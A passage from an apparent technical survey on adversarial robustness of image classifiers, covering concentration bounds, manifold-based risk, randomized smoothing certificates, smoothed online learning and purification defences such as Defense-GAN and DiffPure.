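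Other researchers have estimated concentration directly from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For a given ε, the concentration function is the largest share of the natural distribution that can lie further than ε from a set containing at least half of the data. If this value is small, no classifier can keep many inputs further than ε from such a set. Estimating it requires searching over possible sets, and a poor search makes the data look more concentrated than they are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also object that both datasets have low resolution and that the estimates do not follow the same images as resolution increases.

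### The 2026 tests of input dimension

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI generators, all reduced to several sizes. They estimated the volume of a class by fitting a box around its images, with sides along the images' principal components. They report λ, defined so that the volume is e^(−λn) for n pixel values.

The average λ for the seed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, and it also rose with resolution in the other two datasets. Since U is at least 1 divided by the volume, the cube bound is informative only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π. At 32 × 32 this threshold is 0.25, which is the change produced by turning every pixel of a mid-grey image black or white. Real attacks typically needed a mean squared change between one millionth and one ten-thousandth.

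The volume estimates rely on only 300 photographs per seed class, which the study expanded to 30,000 by flipping, cropping and filtering. A 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 values, almost as many as there are samples, so the sample ranges are too small in many directions. For independent samples of unstructured data, this would add about 0.4 to λ, well below the observed rise of 2.1, but altered copies of the same photographs are not independent. Even so, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to apply to real attacks.

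Attacks get easier as resolution grows, even though the theorem's assumptions fail more badly. The study trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and three datasets. It measured the mean squared change needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and over 20 for generated images as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels.

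These figures describe the change per pixel value. The total Euclidean length of the perturbations rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.2 for generated images. If the tolerated change per pixel value had stayed the same, the length would have grown by a factor of 6.25.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause the trend. The networks seem to account for much of it, because a classifier could avoid the extra vulnerability at high resolution by averaging each 400 × 400 image down to 64 × 64 and passing the result to the smaller network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would tolerate about as much change per pixel value as the smaller network. It would also have the smaller network's clean accuracy, which was typically lower.

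The study also extends the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If the classifier assigns the target label to at least a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker needs an extra distance of at most about √(log(1/V₀)/π), whatever the dimension. When V₀ is 0.001, this bound is about 1.5. In the experiments, the extra distortion shrank as resolution grew, but the proof again assumes a bounded density, so it does not explain the result for real images.

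### In-manifold and normal risk

If the data lie exactly on a manifold, a finite likelihood ratio is possible only for attacks that stay on it. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines two restricted kinds of adversarial risk. In-manifold risk is the share of inputs for which the model makes an error at some point on the manifold within the perturbation budget. Normal risk is the share for which it makes an error at some point within the budget in a direction normal to the manifold at that input.

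Each restricted attacker has only some of the moves of an unrestricted one, so adversarial risk is at least as large as either of these risks. For the upper limit, Zhang and colleagues prove that

adversarial risk(ε) ≤ clean error + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk(ε),

provided ε is small enough that every point within ε of the manifold has a unique nearest point on it.

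The proof takes the point x″ on the manifold nearest to an attacked input x′. Since x′ is at most ε from both x and x″, x and x″ are at most 2ε apart. If the model is wrong at x″, the in-manifold term includes the error. If the model is right at x″ but wrong at x′, there is an error in the normal direction from x″, even if there is none in the normal direction from x. The nearby-normal term covers inputs that are safe from both restricted attacks but lie within 2ε of a point like x″ that has an error in its normal direction.

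Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on circles and planes. The bound held but was often two or three times the measured risk. For a circle divided into four arcs and a budget of 0.25, the measured risk was 31% and the bound was 100%.

A counterexample shows that the nearby-normal term is necessary. The data lie on a line segment of length 1 in the plane, and every input has the same label. The classifier is right on the whole segment, so clean error and in-manifold risk are both zero. Over most of the segment, the decision boundary is 1 above it, out of the attacker's reach. Over n evenly spaced stretches, each 1/n² long, the boundary drops to a height of ε/2.

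Only the inputs in these short stretches have an error directly above or below them, so normal risk is 1/n, or 1% for a budget of 0.1 and n = 100. But no input is further than 0.01 from a stretch, so an attacker can move any input sideways and then across the boundary, which makes adversarial risk 100%. The sideways moves crowd all inputs into stretches that hold only 1% of natural inputs, a factor of 100, and the second move takes them off the manifold.

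According to the abstract, adversarial risk can be positive when both restricted risks are zero, but the counterexample only makes normal risk arbitrarily small. The second part of the theorem rules out a counterexample with both risks exactly zero, because when normal risk is zero, adversarial risk is at most the clean error plus the in-manifold risk at 2ε. The proof of this bound works only if natural inputs occur on every stretch of the manifold, a condition missing from the theorem.

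Without that condition, both restricted risks can be zero. If we remove the noise from x₂ in the running example, all inputs lie at (−1, 0) or (1, 0) on the line x₂ = 0. The decision boundary is 0.05 away in the normal direction, 1 away along the line, and 0.04994 away along the gradient. An attacker with a budget of 0.04995 cannot cause an error with a purely normal or purely in-manifold move, but a move along the gradient, which combines the two directions, causes an error on every input.

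## Adding noise to keep the likelihood ratio finite

Next to a thin data manifold, the natural density drops to zero and the likelihood ratio becomes infinite. Randomized smoothing replaces this ratio with one that the defender controls. The defender adds random noise to every input before classifying it, so an input and its perturbed version become two overlapping distributions of noisy inputs. The likelihood ratio between these distributions depends only on the noise and the perturbation, so it can be computed without knowing the natural density.

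### Voting over noisy copies

Start with any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[ f(x + noise) = c ].

Changing x to x + δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If r is the Euclidean length of δ, the log-ratio of the attacked cloud's density to the clean cloud's density at a noisy input z is

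δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²).

The fixed shift in the running example has a log-ratio of the same form, but the defender now chooses σ, which is no longer a property of the data. The ratio is finite at every z but again has no largest value, so the simplest bound, C × clean error, fails here too. That bound works for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, because the ratio never exceeds e^(‖δ‖₁/b), where b is the scale of the noise and ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates.

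For Gaussian noise, researchers have used progressively better bounds to prove that g gives the same answer everywhere within some radius of x. Such a proof, called a certificate, needs only σ and the vote shares at x. To compare the certificates, suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5 and the winning class gets 99% of the votes.

### Differential privacy and Rényi divergence

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics in such a way that one person's record hardly affects the result. Lecuyer and colleagues applied it to pixels instead of records. It requires that, for every set S of possible outcomes,

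Pr[outcome at x is in S] ≤ C · Pr[outcome at x′ is in S] + β.

This is close to the threshold version of the change-of-measure bound. The ratio may exceed C in places, but β limits how much probability this can add.

Suppose the winner has a vote share of p_A at x and the runner-up has p_B. An attack can lower the winner's share to (p_A − β)/C at worst and raise the runner-up's to C·p_B + β at most. The winner is therefore safe if

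p_A > C²·p_B + (1 + C)·β.

*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) restates this condition and gives σ·log C / √(2·log(1.25/β)) as the radius up to which Gaussian noise satisfies the privacy requirement. The usual proof of this formula requires C ≤ e. With this limit, the best choice of C and β certifies a radius of 0.28 in the example.

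*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) replaced the two constants with the Rényi divergence. For two Gaussian clouds a distance r apart, the divergence of order α is αr²/(2σ²). Running f on the noisy copies cannot increase it, so the votes at x and x′ diverge by no more than the clouds do. With two classes, an attacker has to turn a vote of p against 1 − p into at least a tie. This requires a divergence of

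D = (1/(α − 1)) · log( ½^α · [ p^(1−α) + (1 − p)^(1−α) ] ).

The prediction is therefore safe for every r below σ·√(2D/α), and the defender can choose α to maximize this bound. In the example, the best α is about 1.4, which gives a certified radius of 0.95.

### The Neyman–Pearson certificate

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest radius that the vote shares can guarantee. Of all the base classifiers that would produce the observed vote at x, it considers the one that loses the most votes when the cloud of noisy inputs moves by δ.

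A base classifier must assign the winning class, A, to a region of noisy inputs that has probability p under the clean distribution. The worst such classifier is the one whose region has the least probability under the attacked distribution. Its region, S, contains the inputs with the lowest ratios of attacked to clean density, up to the ratio t at which S reaches clean probability p.

No other region with the same clean probability as S has a lower probability under the attacked cloud. Any such region leaves out part of S and includes an equal amount of clean probability from outside it. The ratio is at most t in the part left out and above t in the part added, so the exchange can only raise the probability under the attacked cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

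For Gaussian noise, the ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not change in any direction perpendicular to it. The region S is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Measured along δ, the noise in the clean cloud has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a region with probability p ends at σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance r towards this boundary, which leaves class A with a vote share of

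Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

Class A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that r must be below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is 1.16. That is four times the radius from differential privacy and about a fifth more than the one from Rényi divergence.

With more than two classes, R is σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]. If the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.38. Treating all the other classes as one class with 40% would give only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues still use the two-class formula in their experiments, because the runner-up usually gets most of the remaining votes.

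The same argument works for discrete inputs, although the regions look different. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) describes a version that groups noisy inputs by their likelihood ratio and fills the groups in order. Suppose the input is a string of bits, the noise flips each bit with probability 0.2, and the winner has 99% of the votes. If an attacker changes one bit, the winner's share cannot fall below 96%. Changing two bits can lower it to 84%, and changing three can lower it to 48%, so the certificate covers changes to up to two bits. These figures don't depend on the length of the string.

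### The exact worst case for a shifted Gaussian

The natural variation of x₂ in the running example is itself Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 0.01. The Neyman–Pearson argument therefore applies to the natural distribution as well as to noise that a defender adds. Among all classifiers with clean error e, a shift of length r against the label can raise the error to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(e) + r/0.01 ).

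The clean error rate is Φ(−5), so the highest possible error rates for shifts of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 are Φ(−3), Φ(−2) and Φ(−1), or 0.13%, 2.3% and 16%. The example's classifier has exactly these error rates because the inputs it misclassifies lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The best of the five earlier bounds was about a quarter to a half higher.

Adding noise at prediction time does not make the tilted classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged and that the certified radius is the input's exact distance to the decision boundary. At (1, 0), with σ = 0.5, the tilted classifier labels 54% of noisy copies correctly, and the certified radius is 0.0499, the length of the shortest successful perturbation. A classifier that used only the sign of x₁ would label 97.7% correctly and have a radius of 1. Training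 on noisy inputs would favour this second classifier.

For a nonlinear base classifier, the certificate may greatly underestimate the robustness of g. Consider a one-dimensional f that returns −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and +1 everywhere else. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier returns +1 at every point on the line, so no perturbation can change its output. At 0, however, f returns +1 on only 54% of noisy inputs, so the certified radius is just 0.1. The radius is this small because it must hold for every f that returns +1 on 54% of noisy inputs, including a linear one.

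*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of this loss to curved decision boundaries. It analyses noise drawn uniformly from a ball, for which the ratio is infinite wherever the attacked ball extends beyond the clean one. In 3,072 dimensions, moving a ball by 5% of its radius leaves only 17% of its volume inside the original ball. A certificate based only on the vote at x must count f as wrong throughout the other 83% of the attacked ball, even if every vote at x was correct.

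Their remedy is to query f under several kinds of noise and use an extended Neyman–Pearson lemma to rule out base classifiers that don't match all the outputs. The extra noise is used only to gather information about f, so it doesn't affect the predictions. In principle the certificate can come as close to the true robustness as the defender wants, but without prior knowledge of f, the number of noise distributions in their proof grows exponentially with dimension. In practice, there often seems to be room for improvement. For nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images that their test networks classified correctly, sampling noise from a slightly larger ball increased the winning class's share of the votes, which proves that the ordinary certificate was too small.

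### Certificates from f-divergences

The Neyman–Pearson region is easy to find for a Gaussian but can be intractable for more complicated noise. In 2020, Dvijotham and colleagues generalised the Rényi approach in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. An f-divergence measures how far an attacked distribution ν is from a clean one μ by averaging a function of their ratio:

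D_h(ν‖μ) = E_μ[ h(ν/μ) ],

where h is convex and h(1) = 0. Choosing h(u) = u·log u gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and h(u) = (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

To certify a prediction, the defender first computes the largest value each chosen divergence can take under any allowed attack. These values limit how far an attack can move the vote shares from the observed ones. The defender then finds the vote shares within those limits that are worst for the winner. If the winner still leads, no allowed attack can change the prediction. The problem is convex and has only three unknowns (the shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes together), so it is quick to solve however large the input is.

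The function h(u) = max(u − C, 0), with C ≥ 1, gives the hockey-stick divergence. This divergence is the smallest β that satisfies the differential privacy condition at a given C, with the attacked distribution on the left-hand side. In the two-class example, at r = 1.16 and C = 15, β is 0.35. The attacked share of the losing class is then at most 15 × 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.50, which is a tie. The privacy condition therefore gives the full Neyman–Pearson radius when C is chosen well and β is exact. The original certificate was smaller because it used a rough formula for β, limited C, and applied the inequality separately to the winner and the runner-up.

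*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends the method to attackers who corrupt training data as well as test inputs. The smoothed classifier is a vote among many models, each trained on a random sample of the training set with noise added to features and labels. If each sample is 100 draws from 50,000 examples, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible samples. The overall likelihood ratio is a ratio of two sums with that many terms, so nobody can compute it directly.

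Rose and Oprea avoid this by pairing each clean sample with its corrupted version. They prove that the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence within each pair. If an attacker has altered 100 of the 50,000 examples, 82% of the samples contain none of them, so those pairs have zero divergence. Even if the alterations are arbitrary, they can change at most 18% of the votes.

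If the attacker can move each altered example by at most σ, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the corrupted samples still overlap with their clean versions. The same calculation then limits the change to 7% of the votes. Rose and Oprea recommend hockey-stick divergences because they can give exact certificates, and Rényi divergences because they add up across independent noise sources. The framework lets defenders combine limits on how many examples an attacker changes, how far each one moves, and how much the test input changes, without deriving a new certificate for each combination.

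### What smoothing costs

A certificate covers the smoothed classifier g but not the base classifier f, which may be as fragile as before. It also guarantees only that g's answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, which is 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. Noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones, so a base classifier trained only on natural images may do badly on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on noisy images. A diffusion model can instead remove the noise before classification.

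Accuracy falls even with this training. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs. Each entry is the share of images that g classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated length.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

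A radius of 0.5 is over three times the average distance at which Shamir and colleagues fooled an ordinary ImageNet network, but it is small for an attack that spreads over the whole image. Even a perturbation of length 1 can change 1,000 pixel values by only 8 levels each out of 255.

The zeros in the table come from sampling. Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the defender estimates a lower bound on p from a finite number of votes. If all 100,000 noisy copies vote for the same class, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take 24 million unanimous votes.

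Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. With 100 copies per image, predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. 65% of the predictions were correct, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to force more abstentions by making the vote nearly even, without having to change which class wins.

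Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation needed by weakening the guarantee. They approve predictions using a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They guarantee that, on average over future inputs, at most a chosen share will have an approved prediction that an attack has changed. In one version, they set the threshold using clean inputs with noise added, applying the same Neyman–Pearson formula to an average over inputs instead of one prediction. To keep wrong approvals below 5% under attacks of length 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the rate on these inputs must be below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%.

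On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images at that radius, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The faster test approved 56% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them only to choose the label. Its measured error rate was 2.3%, within the 5% limit. Unlike an ordinary certificate, the faster test's guarantee holds only if future clean inputs come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, and it may fail for a particular class or group of inputs.

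High dimension limits smoothing mainly when the budget is per pixel. Changing each of d values by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length ε·√d, so a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 5 grey levels to every value on CIFAR-10 but less than 1 on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues show that, under their own Rényi-based definition of robustness, other noise distributions cannot help much, because the Gaussian noise required is within a factor of order √(log d) of the minimum for any additive noise. This holds for both Euclidean and per-pixel budgets.

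Higher resolution partly compensates for this. If an image has twice the width and height, the defender can double σ and then average each 2 × 2 block of pixels, which brings the noise back down to σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that this doubles the certified radius, so a perturbation spread evenly over the image can still change each pixel value by the same amount and remain within the radius.

### From one input to adversarial risk

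Noise also carries a model's average clean error over to its adversarial risk. Consider a classifier that adds noise to the input once and returns f's answer, without taking a vote. If it errs on x with probability e, the Neyman–Pearson bound says that it errs on any input within ε of x with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + ε/σ). This function of e is concave, so averaging it over natural inputs gives

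adversarial risk ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(clean error) + ε/σ ).

If the clean error is 1% and the perturbation budget equals σ, adversarial risk is at most 9.2%. The bound does not depend on the natural density, and it holds even if the data lie on a manifold with no thickness or the attack leaves the support. However, the clean error here is measured on noisy inputs, and for the ImageNet networks above it was far higher than 1%.

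*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) proves bounds of this kind for any randomised classifier whose output distributions at nearby inputs have a small Rényi divergence. One bound limits adversarial risk to a multiple of the clean risk. Another limits it to the clean risk plus a term that depends on the Shannon entropy of the output distribution, which measures how evenly the classifier's outputs are spread over the classes.

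### Adversaries with a bounded ratio

Work on smoothed online learning assumes that the likelihood ratio is bounded. A learner and an adversary play T rounds. In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution, and the learner predicts the label of an input drawn from it and then sees the correct label. The adversary can base its choice on all earlier rounds, but its distribution can't make any input more than 1/s times as likely as it is under a fixed base measure. The bound 1/s is the constant C in the change-of-measure inequality. If s = 1, every input comes from the base measure, and as s approaches 0, the adversary becomes unrestricted.

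The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best model in some class. A learner succeeds if its average regret per round goes to zero. Without a limit on the ratio, it can fail on simple problems. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label depends on whether the input exceeds an unknown threshold. Each round, the adversary can present the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold and choose its label at random. The learner is then wrong half of the time, while some threshold fits all the labels, so its average regret doesn't go to zero.

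Suppose instead that the base measure is uniform and s = 0.1. Once the interval has shrunk to length 0.001, the adversary can draw an input from it with probability at most 1%, and the learner knows the correct label everywhere else.

If the learner knows the base measure, s affects the regret only through a logarithm. Take a class of models with VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The learner can prepare a list of roughly (T/s)^d models such that every model in the class differs from one on the list for at most a share s/T of the base measure. The adversary can raise this share to at most 1/T per round, which costs about one extra mistake in the whole game. A weighted vote over the list, with more weight for models that have done well, then has a regret of roughly

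√( T · d · log(T/s) / 2 ).

With 10,000 rounds, reducing s from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases this by only about 15%.

A learner who does not know the base measure cannot prepare such a list. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, build the list from past inputs and rebuild it as more arrive. Their learner predicts label probabilities and pays the logarithmic loss. They assume that some model in the class gives the true probabilities. For classes whose complexity grows like that of a model with d parameters, they prove a regret of at most about

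√( d · T / s ),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing s by a factor of 100 now increases the bound tenfold. For some richer classes, the bound grows like (T/s)^(2/3).

Liu and Roy also prove that, for some natural classes, no learner can do much better without knowing the base measure. They note that earlier work achieved faster rates when it was known. Their upper bound for a finite class of N models is less informative because it grows like √(T·log N/s), while an average of the models' predictions, weighted by how well each has fitted the past labels, has a regret of at most log N against any adversary.

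Whether a bound grows with 1/s or with log(1/s) matters a lot for images. Suppose the base measure is uniform over all images with 3,072 pixel values, and the adversary must add noise that spreads each value over a tenth of its range. Then s can be as small as 10⁻³⁰⁷², and any bound that grows with 1/s is useless. But log(1/s) is only about 7,000, so a learner who knows the base measure can still reach a low average regret after enough rounds.

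A Gaussian shift, such as the attack in the running example, has an unbounded likelihood ratio, so no value of s covers it. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, generalise the condition to cover such shifts. They require only that the adversary give each set of inputs a probability of at most ρ(b), where b is the set's probability under the base measure and ρ(b) goes to zero with b. For Gaussian shifts of length at most r, the Neyman–Pearson bound gives ρ(b) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + r/σ). Learning is possible under this weaker condition, even when the adversary adapts to the learner.

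Blanchard and Kpotufe also describe exactly which restrictions on the adversary make learning possible. The adversary exploits regions where two models disagree, so the learner fails if the adversary can keep finding such regions and giving them substantial probability, as it did with the unknown threshold. For linear classifiers, a single algorithm succeeds under every restriction that makes learning possible, without knowing which one applies. They mainly studied whether learning is possible at all, so their regret bounds may not be the best achievable.

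### Learning with tolerance

Learning with tolerance still lets the adversary choose any point within ε of x, but it compares the learner's error at that radius with the lowest error that any model in the class achieves at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)·ε. The difference between the two radii lets the learner add noise.

Suppose the learner classifies an attacked input x′ by majority vote over points drawn uniformly from a small ball of radius γε around it. Since x′ is at most ε from x, the small ball lies entirely inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)·ε around x. The density ratio between the uniform distributions on the two balls is therefore at most

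C = (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where d is the number of input dimensions. An attack succeeds only if the base model is wrong on at least half of the small ball, which means that it is wrong on at least a share 1/(2C) of the large one. If the model's average error on points drawn uniformly from the large balls is e, this can happen for at most a share 2C·e of natural inputs.

The comparison uses the larger budget because a model can have a low e only if the correct label rarely changes within the larger ball. In the two dimensions of the running example, γ = 0.1 gives C = 121, so a noisy error of one in 100,000 limits adversarial risk to 0.24%. With 3,072 dimensions and γ = 1, C is 2³⁰⁷² and the bound is vacuous. The tolerance argument needs this factor because all of the model's errors in the large ball could lie inside the small one. The Gaussian certificate has no such factor because it depends only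 on the overlap of the two clouds along δ.

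## Returning inputs to dense regions before classifying them

Adversarial purification changes an input before classification to move it back to where natural data are common. The classifier stays the same, so purification is a practical test of the off-manifold account. If an input causes an error because it has left the data manifold, moving it back should remove the error.

In the running example, projecting an input onto the line x₂ = 0 cancels any vertical perturbation, so the classifier receives (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and is always right. Without the projection, a shift of 0.05 makes it wrong half of the time.

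Even an exact projection cannot undo movement along the manifold. The projected point may be up to 2ε from the original input, as in the proof by Zhang and colleagues. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, that point has the right label, but the classifier may still misclassify it. If the classes are closer together, the nearest natural point may belong to another class.

### Projection onto a generator's range

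The manifold of real images is unknown, so a generative model has to approximate it. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short random code z into an image. For each input x, the defence searches for the code that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and gives G(z) to the classifier. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting codes.

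The defence raised one network's accuracy under the one-step gradient attack from 21.7% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 10.2% to 87.9% on Fashion MNIST. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

Other results in the same paper suggest that this attack was too weak. When the attacker knew neither the classifier nor the defence and built the perturbations on a substitute network, the same classifier scored 91–93% on MNIST and 48–59% on Fashion MNIST. An attacker with full knowledge could have used those perturbations too, so worst-case accuracy must be lower than 98.8% and 87.9%.

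Attackers had difficulty computing a gradient through Defense-GAN's long search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) approximated that gradient and reduced the defence's accuracy on MNIST to 55%, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to about 4. The same approach reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which moves images towards higher likelihood, from a claimed 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10.

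*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also describes a search for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which changes the code z instead of the pixels. The search always succeeded, and the images it found were on average about 2.1 from the original digit, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the undefended network. Part of the 2.1 is reconstruction error, because the generator cannot reproduce most digits exactly. A perfect projection onto the generator's outputs would leave these images unchanged, so the attack would defeat an ideal version of Defense-GAN. It did not defeat the real version because the defence's imperfect search often moved the images elsewhere.

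These images show that adversarial examples exist on the generator's manifold. That manifold would have to be the same as the data manifold for the images to refute the claim that adversarial examples must leave the data manifold.

### Generators that join separate classes

A generator's manifold can differ from the data manifold even after perfect training. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, and the set of Gaussian codes is connected. If the natural data consist of several separate pieces, the generator therefore has to produce some images in the gaps between them.

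*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2020) compares the regions where the generator's density and the data's density exceed a suitable threshold. If the generator's latent codes come from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the data have components, the two regions have different numbers of separate pieces. Some points therefore have a density above the threshold under the generator but below it in the data, and a projection can return such a point.

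In the running example, a generator with a single Gaussian code must connect the clusters at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) by some path. Suppose the path passes through (0.9, −0.05). An attacker can move an input from (1, 0) to that point, a distance of 0.11, and projecting it onto the generator's range does not move it back. The classifier's output there is 0.9 − 20 × 0.05 = −0.1, so it misclassifies a point that never occurs naturally.

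Jang and colleagues tested projection on three two-dimensional datasets whose classes lie on separate curves: half-moons, spirals and circles. They pushed points 0.2 off their curves and projected them back with a flow model. On average, the projected points ended up 0.65, 1.52 and 0.70 from their original positions, much further than the perturbation moved them. In some cases the search began on the wrong curve and stayed there, and in others it followed a bridge between curves.

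Giving each class its own Gaussian and training the model class by class reduced these distances to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18. This fix requires knowing how many pieces the data form, and photographs of a single class may form several. The experiments covered only toy data.

### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the search for a nearby image with noise. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the input x′ with Gaussian noise up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1:

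x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. A diffusion model trained on natural images then removes the noise in small steps, and the classifier receives the result. The diffusion model needs no adversarial examples for training and no knowledge of the classifier.

The argument for DiffPure is that noise makes natural and attacked inputs harder to tell apart. Let p_t and q_t be their distributions after noise up to time t. Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_t‖q_t) keeps falling as t grows, unless the distributions are already equal. The proof, which *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) adapts to sound recordings, shows that the divergence falls at a rate of

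½ · β(t) · E[ ‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖² ],

where β(t) is the rate of adding noise and the average is over p_t. The divergence therefore falls fastest where the two scores differ most. Denoising cannot reverse the gain, because applying the same process to two distributions never increases the divergence between them.

For two Gaussians with equal variance, the divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, a formula that *CLIPure* (2025) uses to analyse purification. In the running example, noise of standard deviation τ reduces the divergence for inputs with label +1 from 12.5 nats to

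0.05² / ( 2 · (0.01² + τ²) ).

The table shows the effect of adding this noise to both coordinates after a vertical attack of 0.05. It assumes a perfect denoiser, which picks a natural input at random, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the noisy input.

| Noise τ | Divergence after noise, in nats | Error after purification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 6.25 | 0.6% |
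| 0.1 | 0.12 | 4 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 22% |

Noise of 0.1 hides the vertical shift but leaves the two clusters well separated, so the error returns almost to its clean value. With more noise the divergence keeps falling, but the denoiser sometimes returns an input to the wrong cluster. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this a purification error in *NADD* and point out that the divergence theorem does not rule it out. The theorem compares distributions of inputs and does not involve their labels.

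### How much noise images can take

The running example has a good noise level because the classes are 2 apart and the perturbation is only 0.05 long. The range of suitable noise levels is much narrower for images. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels, over five times the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel value.

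Even this much noise does not hide a perturbation spread over the whole image. If all 3,072 values change by 8 levels, the divergence between noisy copies of the original and attacked images is about 53 nats. Someone who knew both images could tell the copies apart almost every time. The divergence between the full distributions may be lower, but the theorem does not quantify the difference. DiffPure's success at this noise level therefore depends on what remains of the perturbation having little effect on the denoiser's output.

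A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the original by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, when no purification takes place, because it accounts for the harm done by noise but not the benefit. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* grew, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) attributes the drop in clean accuracy to the diffusion model's tendency to produce images like its training data instead of the input.

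Staying close to the input can also preserve the perturbation. Nie and colleagues compared purifiers on detecting eyeglasses in photographs of faces. With a variational autoencoder, accuracy was 99.4% on clean images but zero under attack, probably because the autoencoder reproduced the perturbation along with the face. A generative adversarial network scored 97.8% on clean images and 10.8% under attack when it searched for the best-matching code, and 94.0% and 75.0% when an encoder computed the code directly. DiffPure scored 93.8% and 90.6%. Samangouei and colleagues had seen the same effect in Defense-GAN, whose accuracy under attack fell again when the search ran for too many steps. A generator that can reproduce perturbations covers more than the data manifold, so a close match doesn't prove that the image is natural.

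### Stronger evaluations

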